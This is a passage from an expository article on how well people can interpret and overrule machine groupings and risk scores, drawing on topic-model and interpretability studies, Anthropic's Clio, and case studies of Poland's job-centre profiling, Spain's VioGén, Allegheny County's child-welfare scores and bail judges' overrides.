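Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that experts who label without a model's help avoid anchoring but make many errors because they lack support. For judging AI-written answers, Dietz proposes that experts decide what information an answer should contain and that the model only search for it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that if the majority view of a few annotators is the standard, a model that classifies cases differently will score badly even where its labels are defensible. The study suggests having experts examine the disputed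 cases. If those experts also don't know which label came from the model, they can accept its label when it is right without deferring to it, but they will still miss any error that the model and the annotators share.

An unassisted sample also tests only the labels people are allowed to use. The water company's staff, working unassisted with the same five headings, would agree with the model about most of the brown-water complaints. To notice the missing group, they would have to write their own headings, as Choi's unassisted experts did. If the clusters had no names, the staff would have no definition to apply.

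## Can people make sense of clusters they did not build?

A reviewer who opens an unnamed cluster has to work out what its members share before judging whether any of them is out of place. The name the reviewer gives the cluster is a guess at its definition, and someone else may guess differently. No dataset has a single correct clustering, so researchers can't check these guesses against a correct answer and have to test them indirectly. They add an item that doesn't belong to a group and see who finds it, or ask several people to name the same group and compare the names.

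### The odd word out

In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced *word intrusion*, a test for topic models. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics, and ranks the words in each topic. The tester takes a topic's top five words and adds an intruder, a word that ranks low in this topic but high in another. People see all six in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Most people would probably pick out "vendors" from a list that also contains "spacecraft", "astronauts", "earth", "meteors" and "nasa".

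*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that the word intrusion test is based on the idea that an intruder is easier to spot when the other words point to a recognisable category. A topic's score is the share of people who pick the intruder, which *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) calls model precision. Someone guessing would be right one time in six.

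*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) reports that Chang's team found less coherent topics in models with a higher likelihood, a standard statistical measure of fit to the text. Builders could therefore raise a model's likelihood while making its topics harder for anyone else to read.

Many developers now skip the human test and calculate coherence from how often a topic's top words occur near one another. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested this measure on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students picked out the one intruder among five words 90% of the time in topics from a method called BERTopic, and 69% of the time in topics from Top2Vec, the worst of the six methods. The automatic measure had ranked Top2Vec first and BERTopic fifth.

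Some intruders were harder to spot than others because they were close in meaning to the topic's own words. Adjusting for this did not change how the methods ranked, although the margins of error for individual models were wide.

Five other students took a new test, *word mixing*, in which they saw eight words and said whether these came from one topic or two. The researchers built each mixed set from two topics whose top words were close in meaning, according to a separate embedding model. Top2Vec did best on this test, so its topics were relatively easy to tell apart, even though people struggled to see what the words in each one had in common. The students agreed with one another much less about mixed sets (a kappa of 0.27) than the first group had about intruders (0.69), so it seems harder to tell whether words come from one topic or two similar ones than to spot a stray word.

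Prouteau and colleagues point out that topics can be coherent and distinct and still miss much of what the documents discuss. The water company's word lists for billing and leaks could pass both tests even if neither list included a word about discoloured water.

### Reading the documents

People who see only a cluster's keywords can misread it. In *Comparing Human-Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE*, Eklund, Forsman and Drewes compared people who saw keywords with people who saw documents, using 21 clusters of news articles, Wikipedia biographies and Yelp reviews. In their survey method, CIPHE, each person receives ten documents drawn at random from a cluster, marks those that don't belong, names the group, and rates it on questions such as whether it provokes negative feelings. Other people saw ten keywords, including one that didn't belong, and answered the same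 questions. Each survey had 22 participants.

One cluster contained reviews of Reading Terminal Market in Philadelphia. Its keywords included "reading", "terminal", "amish" and "produce", and it got the lowest intrusion score, but people who opened the reviews found it highly coherent. Another cluster held news about a security threat to Taylor Swift's concerts, but the keywords looked like those of any concert tour. The only hint was "vienna", the city where the organisers had cancelled a show. People who read the articles reported much more negative feeling than those who saw the keywords.

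The two groups of readers gave significantly different ratings in 31 of 63 comparisons, compared with about three expected by chance. The researchers picked most of the clusters because they expected keywords to work especially well or badly on them, so this proportion doesn't apply to clusters in general. Keywords usually conveyed the main subject but lost tone, opinion and other features of the texts.

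Reading the documents did not always reveal the shared feature either. One cluster contained biographies of female writers, and Eklund and colleagues report that CIPHE's readers understood this while only one keyword reader did. But only eight of the 23 names the paper lists from people who read the biographies mention women, and the most common name was "authors/writers". Some people may have noticed that all the subjects were women and thought it not worth including. Either way, someone who later used the name "authors" would not learn that the men were in another cluster.

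A group of texts can also seem coherent just because the whole collection shares a topic. The algorithm left some Yelp reviews unassigned because they weren't close enough to any cluster. People who read a sample of them found it easier to interpret than the cluster about vets. Most Yelp reviews are about food, so almost any handful looks like a group of restaurant reviews. The researchers suggest telling people judging clusters what the whole collection has in common and asking them for something more specific.

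A second experiment, with 180 people, covered all 36 clusters in two weeks of British news, plus the articles left unclustered. Readers accepted nearly every article in clusters about a single event, such as the death of the singer Liam Payne. In broad clusters such as music and weather, they typically accepted about eight in ten. Eklund and colleagues suggest splitting the broad clusters if an application can tolerate only a few misplaced articles. Each reader saw a cluster in isolation, so readers could identify articles that didn't belong in it but not articles that were missing from it.

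### Does the name work on new documents?

Because a name that fits the documents a person has read may not fit others in the group, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, asked people to name a group and then apply the name to new documents. Each person read seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and wrote a name for it. They then saw seven more documents, one at a time, and rated how well each fitted the name from 1 to 5. These ranged from documents that the model tied closely to the topic to one that had almost nothing to do with it. Finally, each person ranked the seven new documents by how well they represented the category.

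The experiment formed topics in three ways from Wikipedia articles and summaries of US Congress bills. At least three people rated each topic from 1 to 5. The table shows their agreement, measured on a scale like kappa's.

| How the groups were formed | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| **MALLET, a classical topic model** | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| **CTM, a neural topic model** | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| **BERTopic, which clusters embeddings** | 0.57 | 0.32 |
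| **Existing Wikipedia categories** | 0.80 | not tested |

The last row is a check on the task itself. When the documents in a group did share a category, people who named it separately mostly agreed about which new documents fitted. The low figures for bills are therefore more likely to come from the topics, or from the readers' unfamiliarity with legislation, than from confusing instructions. One topic of bills had the keywords "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card", and the names people gave it included "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Individual Protection Laws". A researcher counting bills under the first name would measure something different from a researcher using the second.

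Hoyle and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the model's estimate of how strongly each document belonged to the topic. People usually agreed with one another more than with the model, and for several BERTopic topics their ratings were negatively correlated with the model's estimates. MALLET, which is about 20 years old, did at least as well as the newer methods.

Comparing how well people agree with one another and how well they agree with the model helps to locate a fault. If people disagree with one another, the topic is often too broad or mixes several themes. If they agree with one another but not with the model, the model has more likely put documents in the wrong topic. A single reviewer can't tell these faults apart, because disagreement between people shows up only when several of them judge the same topic.

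The same limit applies when a language model replaces the reviewer. The best models did these tasks about as well as a randomly chosen participant, which would make large tests much cheaper. But the model replaces only one person, so it does not show disagreement among several people, which Hoyle and colleagues note is a strong sign of a bad topic.

### Ready-made topics and home-made ones

People usually want topics to help them learn about a collection, not to grade the topics. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) gave 120 people questions that required connecting several documents. Half worked on congressional bills and half on 2,000 invented science fiction summaries. Everyone answered first from general knowledge and then again with one of four tools. One tool supplied keyword lists from a classical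 topic model, and two supplied topics written by a language model. With the fourth, people built their own topics by reading documents and accepting, changing or rejecting names a language model suggested.

Answers generally moved closer to the reference answers with every tool. When judges compared answers in pairs, they liked those from people who had built their own topics best. Based on the researchers' preference scores, such an answer would beat one from the best ready-made topics about 58% of the time for bills and 60% for stories. The advantage may come partly from reading, since building topics meant going through documents one by one. People also complained about the effort of building topics.

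Ready-made topics failed most clearly on the stories. TopicGPT, one of the language-model tools, summed up a collection written around 16 themes as "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. Like Clio's catch-all title for questions about geopolitics, the name is accurate but too broad to be much use. On the bills, where TopicGPT's topics were more specific, 13% of its users copied topic descriptions into their answers. Li and colleagues observe that this copying made answers more consistent with one another, so consistency is poor evidence that people understood the collection.

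The people who built their own topics approved 93% of the names suggested for bills and 62% of those suggested for stories. Li and colleagues conclude that supervision adds little on simple material like the bills. That may be right, but the 93% could also come from people approving too readily, and nobody labelled the same documents without suggestions for comparison.

### When a coherent group leads to a false conclusion

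A few clusters come with a claim that someone can test. Developers use *slice discovery* algorithms to find where an image model fails. These algorithms group similar pictures that the model often got wrong. A person then describes the weakness, for example that the model misses stop signs in snow. The company might respond by collecting more photographs of snowy roads, which would waste money if the description is wrong.

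*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled test of whether such descriptions are true. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs with many failures. The researchers made another 20 groups by picking failures at random.

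The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. A group appeared as 20 photographs, with red borders around those where the model had missed the object. Participants wrote one description of where the model did badly, selected the photographs that matched it and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

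To check a description, the researchers searched for photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of typical photographs of the same object. They were able to make this comparison for 136 of the descriptions, those with at least 15 matching photographs.

| How the group was chosen | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
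|---|---|---|
| **Random failures** | 35% | 8.8 |
| **PlaneSpot** | 49% | 12.8 |
| **Domino** | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's groups helped participants more than random failures did, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. PlaneSpot's lead over random failures could be due to chance. Yet participants found both algorithms' groups easier to describe than random failures, so feeling that they understood a group was not a reliable sign that they did.

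The number of matching photographs was no better a guide. Among the groups from the two algorithms, its rank correlation with the size of the model's accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise together. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. A strong relationship is unlikely, but with only about 85 descriptions, a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

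Johnson and colleagues trace the problem to how the algorithms choose examples. Suppose the water company's model mislabels 15% of all complaints and the same share of the 200 complaints about meters, which is 30. An algorithm looking for similar complaints with many errors might return 20 about meters, 18 of them mislabelled. A reviewer would see that all 20 are about meters and wrongly conclude that the model is bad at meter complaints. The algorithm has returned 18 of the 30 errors but only two of the 170 meter complaints that the model labelled correctly. A random sample of 20 meter complaints would include about three mislabelled ones, the same rate as for complaints overall.

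Studying the 20 examples carefully can't correct this, because they exclude the successes that would contradict the description. The reviewer needs other complaints about meters, chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. Some participants asked for something similar, and one wanted to retrieve more images to see how good a description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let people test a description as they write it and that search especially for counterexamples.

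The participants also described the same groups differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, including one of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. More than one description can be true, since a model may fail on both dark photographs and crowded ones. But if an organisation asks only one person to name such a group, the weakness it records will often depend on whom it asked.

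The correctness figures are estimates, because the researchers used an image-search model to find matching photographs, and changing the search method changed the model's measured accuracy. The main findings held under all three methods they tried. The photographs showed familiar things, so the results may not apply to X-rays or other material that specialists know better than the developers do.

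### Three experts and 16,384 features

Some groupings that people try to name are inside a language model. As the model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find it hard to say what any single number stands for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild the whole list from a small number of reusable patterns, called *features*. In the usual notation:

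f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations, f gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network learns the tables of weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. It is trained to make x̂ close to x while leaving nearly all of f at zero. In the example below, x has 3,584 numbers and f has 16,384, and typically fewer than 1% of the features are active at once.

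Like a cluster, a feature picks out a set of passages without a definition, and someone has to name it afterwards. Unlike a k-means cluster, it can share passages with other features. One feature might respond to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another to misspellings such as "freind". There are too many features to name by hand, so researchers have language models write and score the explanations.

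In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts who research the inner workings of models audit 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the software could show passages that activated it, explanations from three language models and automatic scores for those explanations.

The experts first compared pairs of similar features to see whether the border between them made sense. They then judged whether the explanations fitted the passages. When an explanation did not fit, they decided whether it had missed shared wording, missed a shared context, or failed because the passages had nothing in common.

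The first step revealed faults that can't be seen by examining one feature alone. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and another responded only to "state". The explanation of each was accurate. An expert noticed only by comparing the two features that the first covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary exception.

Each expert worked for about two hours and assigned final categories by hand to between 85 and 106 features. A classifier learned from these decisions and labelled the rest, a step called propagation. A few manual decisions could lead to many labels. One expert marked six features as having explanations that missed shared wording, and that category had 1,187 features after propagation. Another marked three and ended with 70.

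To measure quality, one of the researchers labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. The researcher consulted labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all the categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Labels compared with the reference set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| **Automatic scores alone** | 0.36 |
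| **One expert, by hand and propagated** | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| **Two experts combined** | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| **Three experts combined** | 0.62 |
| **One expert, labels made by hand only** | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| **One expert, propagated labels only** | 0.23 to 0.29 |

A single expert's complete audit was barely better than automatic scoring, but their errors differed. Automatic scoring identified only 10% of the features whose passages had nothing in common, and rated 58% of them well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87%. Expert review would therefore help a lot in ruling out meaningless features before relying on the rest.

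Little of the rise from about 0.4 to 0.62 came from experts correcting one another. Pooling the three experts' work gave all 233 features at least one label made by hand. Replacing propagated labels with these produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting produced a net gain of nine. The group's 0.62 is also no better than what individual experts achieved on the features they had examined themselves.

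The group's score therefore covers only features that somebody had looked at. Nobody has reference labels for the other roughly 16,000 features, whose labels are all propagated. Propagation may work better on those, because the software had steered the experts towards difficult cases, but nobody has tested this. At the experts' pace, one person would need about 360 hours to go through every feature by hand, which is a lot for one study but not for a company that plans to rely on the results.

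One of the three experts tended to read the machine-written explanations before the passages. For a feature whose explanations centred on "missing", this expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations. The expert later looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, then did the same with two other features. Kim and colleagues report that the other two experts, who formed their own idea from the passages first, did not show this bias.

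Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend showing the evidence before the explanations. The advice is sensible, but this case supports it only weakly. The expert's first decisions went against the explanations, so the expert may have searched too literally rather than deferred to the machine. Three reversals by one person can't establish the effect of reading order. That would take an experiment that varies when people see the machine's answer.

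The other figures have limits too. Three experts are too few to show how experts in general would perform. The reference set depends on one researcher's reading of the categories, with help from a language model, and Kim and colleagues say that it is not independent ground truth. Two of the five categories had only 16 and 11 features in the set, yet each counts for a fifth of the macro-F1. For all three experts, their own labels were much better than the propagated ones, so that finding is more reliable than any single score.

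### Names without members

Analysts who use Clio, Anthropic's system for clustering conversations, usually can't do what these experts did, because Clio protects users' privacy by showing analysts the names and descriptions of clusters but not the conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* lists Clio as one way the company studies the use of its products.

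The model that names the clusters has instructions to leave out private information. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model deletes any whose description still contains private details. A model then groups the remaining clusters into broader ones and names those too. Analysts can start from a few dozen headings and work down to the narrower clusters, or explore a map coloured by a feature such as language or how often Claude refused.

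Before an analyst reads a top-level heading, a model has summarised the conversations and named both the clusters and the groups of clusters. Detail can disappear at each step, much as the threat to the concerts disappeared from the keywords. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a varied cluster may get too broad a name, that a name may not describe every member, and that the headings above it may simplify too much. They treat the results as leads to check further before anyone bases a decision on them.

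Besides checking clusters by hand, the team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations. A model had generated them from a list of broad categories, each divided into narrower ones, so the team knew where every conversation belonged. Clio formed its own small clusters and assigned them to the broad categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A separate privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

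The 94% result is good evidence that the steps work together when the topics are distinct. It is weaker evidence about real conversations, whose topics overlap, and about narrow clusters, because the test scored only the broad categories. The test also checked only where conversations were placed, so it didn't measure what an analyst would conclude from reading the cluster names. The experiments with CIPHE and slice discovery suggest that analysts' conclusions should be tested separately.

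In safety investigations, a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts and, under strict controls, read flagged conversations. In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together and removed them.

Clusters also helped the team find mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The team had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where these ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison would not have revealed errors that the model and the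 classifiers both made.

Anthropic contrasts this bottom-up approach with tests that require people to know in advance what they are looking for. Clustering has the same advantage over a fixed list of categories, and it might well have grouped the brown-water complaints. But several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so an analyst who counts only one will underestimate how common it is. Clio also can't pick out a single extreme case of misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. An analyst who finds no cluster about a particular danger therefore can't conclude that it is absent.

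## What happened where officials could overrule a score or category?

Officials who review a score or category can usually see the individual case, which Clio's analysts cannot, and they can change the result. They also have more to lose than participants in an experiment. A job-centre clerk who rejects the computer's result may have to defend the change to a supervisor, and a judge may release someone who goes on to commit a crime.

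### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, Profile I held the 2% to 5% who seemed likely to find work quickly. About two thirds were in Profile II, which received most of the money. Around 30% were in Profile III. They had serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

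The software used 24 data points. Eight of them, including age, gender and disability, came from the person's registration. A clerk entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return" to it, multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the results with fixed boundaries. It then recommended a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

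Clerks changed the profile in just under 1% of cases according to early figures, and in less than 4% according to a later estimate. AlgorithmWatch says this was because clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each decision in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They also had to justify a profile that differed from the computer's, but not one that matched it. In the emissions experiment, people rejected fewer figures because of a similar extra requirement.

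Clerks did not necessarily trust the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Some clerks also adjusted the answers they typed in to get the profile they wanted. These cases would appear in a log of overrides as acceptances, although the clerks had in effect overruled the computer before it produced a result.

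### A formula that came before the law

Parliament's act required the job centres to give people help appropriate to their needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for staff to consider, without specifying how much each should count. The formula gave every answer a fixed number of points. It also narrowed the factors. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire allowed only one main reason.

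Another question was what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The ministry's handbook classed every answer as favourable except a refusal to do anything. One of these favourable answers was working without a contract, although the Labour Code required employers to provide a written one.

Ministry officials wanted about 20% of people in Profile I, 60% in Profile II and 20% in Profile III, and a statistician adjusted the formula to come close to those shares. The resulting boundaries had little to do with people's needs. An internal report gave practical, economic and strategic reasons for the split. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected the change to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had analysed whether the profiles matched people's chances of finding a job.

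This is a scheme error, which a clerk could not have found by interviewing one person carefully. The clerk might have noticed that an applicant needed training and moved them to Profile II, but only someone with the ministry's documents could have known that the boundary came from a quota.

The formula could hardly have been designed to follow the law, because most of the formula existed before the law did. The team had a preliminary version by January 2013. The ministry published its draft of the act that July, and parliament passed the act in March 2014.

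People outside the job centres exposed the faults. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because it scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in Profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

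### VioGén and partner violence in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. The Interior Ministry launched the system in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the version introduced in 2019, an officer interviewed the woman, checked other evidence and then answered 35 questions about weapons, threats, jealousy, substance abuse and similar signs of danger. VioGén gave each answer a weight, added the weights and assigned one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women at the lowest levels received little more than follow-up calls, while women at the extreme level could get a police guard around the clock.

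*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers could raise the risk level the system assigned but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish research group, did the audit without access to the system's data. The audit also reports that, when setting the cut-offs for an earlier version, the developers wanted to miss few women in danger but also wanted the number at each level to suit the resources available for protection. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, and fewer than 1% were at the two highest.

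Officers kept the risk level VioGén assigned in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The study predates several revisions of the system. Spanish officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that The Star republished.

The newspaper also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners had killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. At least 247 women had been killed in this way since 2007, but the ministry would not release all of their ratings. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) mistakenly gives the figure as 55 of 247 instead of 55 of 98.

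One of the women was Stefany González Escarraman, who went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge could have acted as a second check on that rating, but instead cited it, along with her husband's lack of a criminal record, in refusing her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

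Officers also depend on what they are told, and women may leave out important facts because they are afraid, ashamed or financially dependent on the man. The officer and the formula then lack the same information, and the officer has no reason to raise the level. Other people may know more. VioGén had rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low before her husband killed her in 2022. Staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they and her neighbours told the newspaper that the police had not interviewed them.

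### The ministry's defence and VioGén 2

The Interior Ministry argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Some were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and others by a different partner. The ministry also notes that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, says there would be more violence without it.

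The fall in repeat attacks is large, but it doesn't show how much VioGén contributed. Police practice, the law and women's willingness to report violence could all have changed over the same years. Eticas notes that researchers cannot deny some women an assessment to create a comparison group. There is better evidence that the formula has some ability to predict repeat attacks. A 2017 study by López Ossorio's team found that in 66% to 80% of pairs, it ranked a woman who was attacked again above one who was not.

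Spain has since introduced VioGén 2, in October 2024, and a new police protocol, which started on 1 July 2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The protocol removed the negligible risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme, according to the trade union confederation CCOO. Officers must now collect more information about each woman's circumstances, and the women receive personal protection plans, according to Sanz Gallardo. *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026) records an agreement to bring the Extremadura region's services into the system.

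Removing the negligible level affects a large group, since 45% of active cases were at that level in 2021. An officer who distrusted the label could only have raised the risk level for one woman at a time. Whether the change protects anyone depends on what the police now do for women rated low risk.

### What 95% and 55 of 98 leave out

The acceptance rate does not measure whether officers changed the right cases. Suppose they keep VioGén's level in 950 of 1,000 cases and raise it in 50, an acceptance rate of 95%. If the level was too low in exactly those 50 cases, officers corrected every mistake. If it was too low in 50 other cases, they missed every mistake and used scarce protection where it wasn't needed, but the rate is still 95%. VioGén's acceptance rate also includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it.

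The homicide figure also leaves out the women who survived. When the New York Times investigated, about 83% of active cases were rated negligible or low risk. If the ratings had been unrelated to danger, about 81 of the 98 victims would have been in those groups, but 55 were. This suggests that women rated medium or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women rated lower. The estimate is rough because the share of cases at each level has varied over the years. The true difference in danger may be greater, since police protection should have saved some women at the higher levels.

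VioGén therefore seems to have distinguished more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones while still giving most of the women who died a reassuring rating. Neither fact shows how well officers reviewed those ratings. To judge that, someone would have to read the 55 files for what each officer knew or could have found out. They would also need to read files on women who survived, because hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were.

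Even a complete set of files might not show whether an override was right. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level to high, and the police guard her home, which keeps her former partner away. The records will show a high rating and no attack, just as they would if she had never been in danger.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

Researchers use the term *selective labels problem* for cases where a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, when a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the defendant returns and whether the police make a new arrest, but it can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

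Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants with the same score, and eight of those released miss court or are arrested again. An analyst could assume that the 20 detained defendants would have behaved the same way, which would add two more. But the judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. The real number among those 20 could be anything from zero to 20, so the judge's decision could look excellent or pointless depending on the assumption.

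*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes another difficulty, the *omitted payoff problem*. An official may override a score for reasons unrelated to what it predicts. For example, a judge passing sentence can consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, and so may agree with the score but still depart from the recommendation.

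### Child-welfare scores computed from wrong data

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusual test. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 they began seeing a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the predicted risk that the agency would remove a child from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal was in the top three bands, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", though staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

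Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with those shown on screen. Most were the same or close. Their analysis covered 11,802 calls and excluded those that staff had to investigate.

The clearest result concerns calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

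| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Calls that staff sent for investigation | Investigated calls that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower than the correct score** | almost 60% | more than half |
| **Correct or too high** | about 30% | 15% |

If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. They could also have produced the difference in the table by ignoring the score, but there is evidence that they used the tool. Among calls whose correct score would have triggered the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the share among all calls stayed at about 45%.

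Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, so the 57% does not measure how often staff failed to correct an error. Below the highest scores, overestimates had little visible effect on what staff did.

It helped that the hotline staff heard the call, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's history in a system where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would be as good at reading the records for themselves.

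The study shows that staff could compensate for bad inputs. It doesn't show whether they could tell when a properly working model was wrong, because the "correct" score was itself only the model's estimate. Staff also seem to have compensated without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing them the values behind each score might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

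Selective labels also limit the findings, because the agency learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated. The last column of the table suggests that many of the extra investigations were justified, but it can't show how many children staff missed among the calls they turned away.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

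Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases overall, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. They still took its recommendations into account. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points between scores of 5 and 6, where the recommendation changed.

To evaluate these overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct because more people are free. Holding the release rate constant separates this leniency from skill at choosing whom to release.

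The comparison requires an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random among people arrested at similar times, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low scores, and 10% of those released commit misconduct, meaning that they miss court or face a new arrest. Another judge releases 90%, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Extending a straight line through these two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if a judge released everyone in the group, as the algorithm would. Angelova and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation at many score cut-offs to match the judges' different release rates.

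Using their estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the estimate, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

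The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way as their colleagues, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The report included details that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a full description of the charges, and warnings from a pretrial officer about threats or mental illness.

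The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predicted more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

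These results depend on the line between judges continuing as expected up to 100%, and on judges trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city required that, which makes bail a better test than sentencing. The findings were also similar under several other methods and definitions of misconduct. However, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones, so a court couldn't use them to decide which judges may override the algorithm.

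### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

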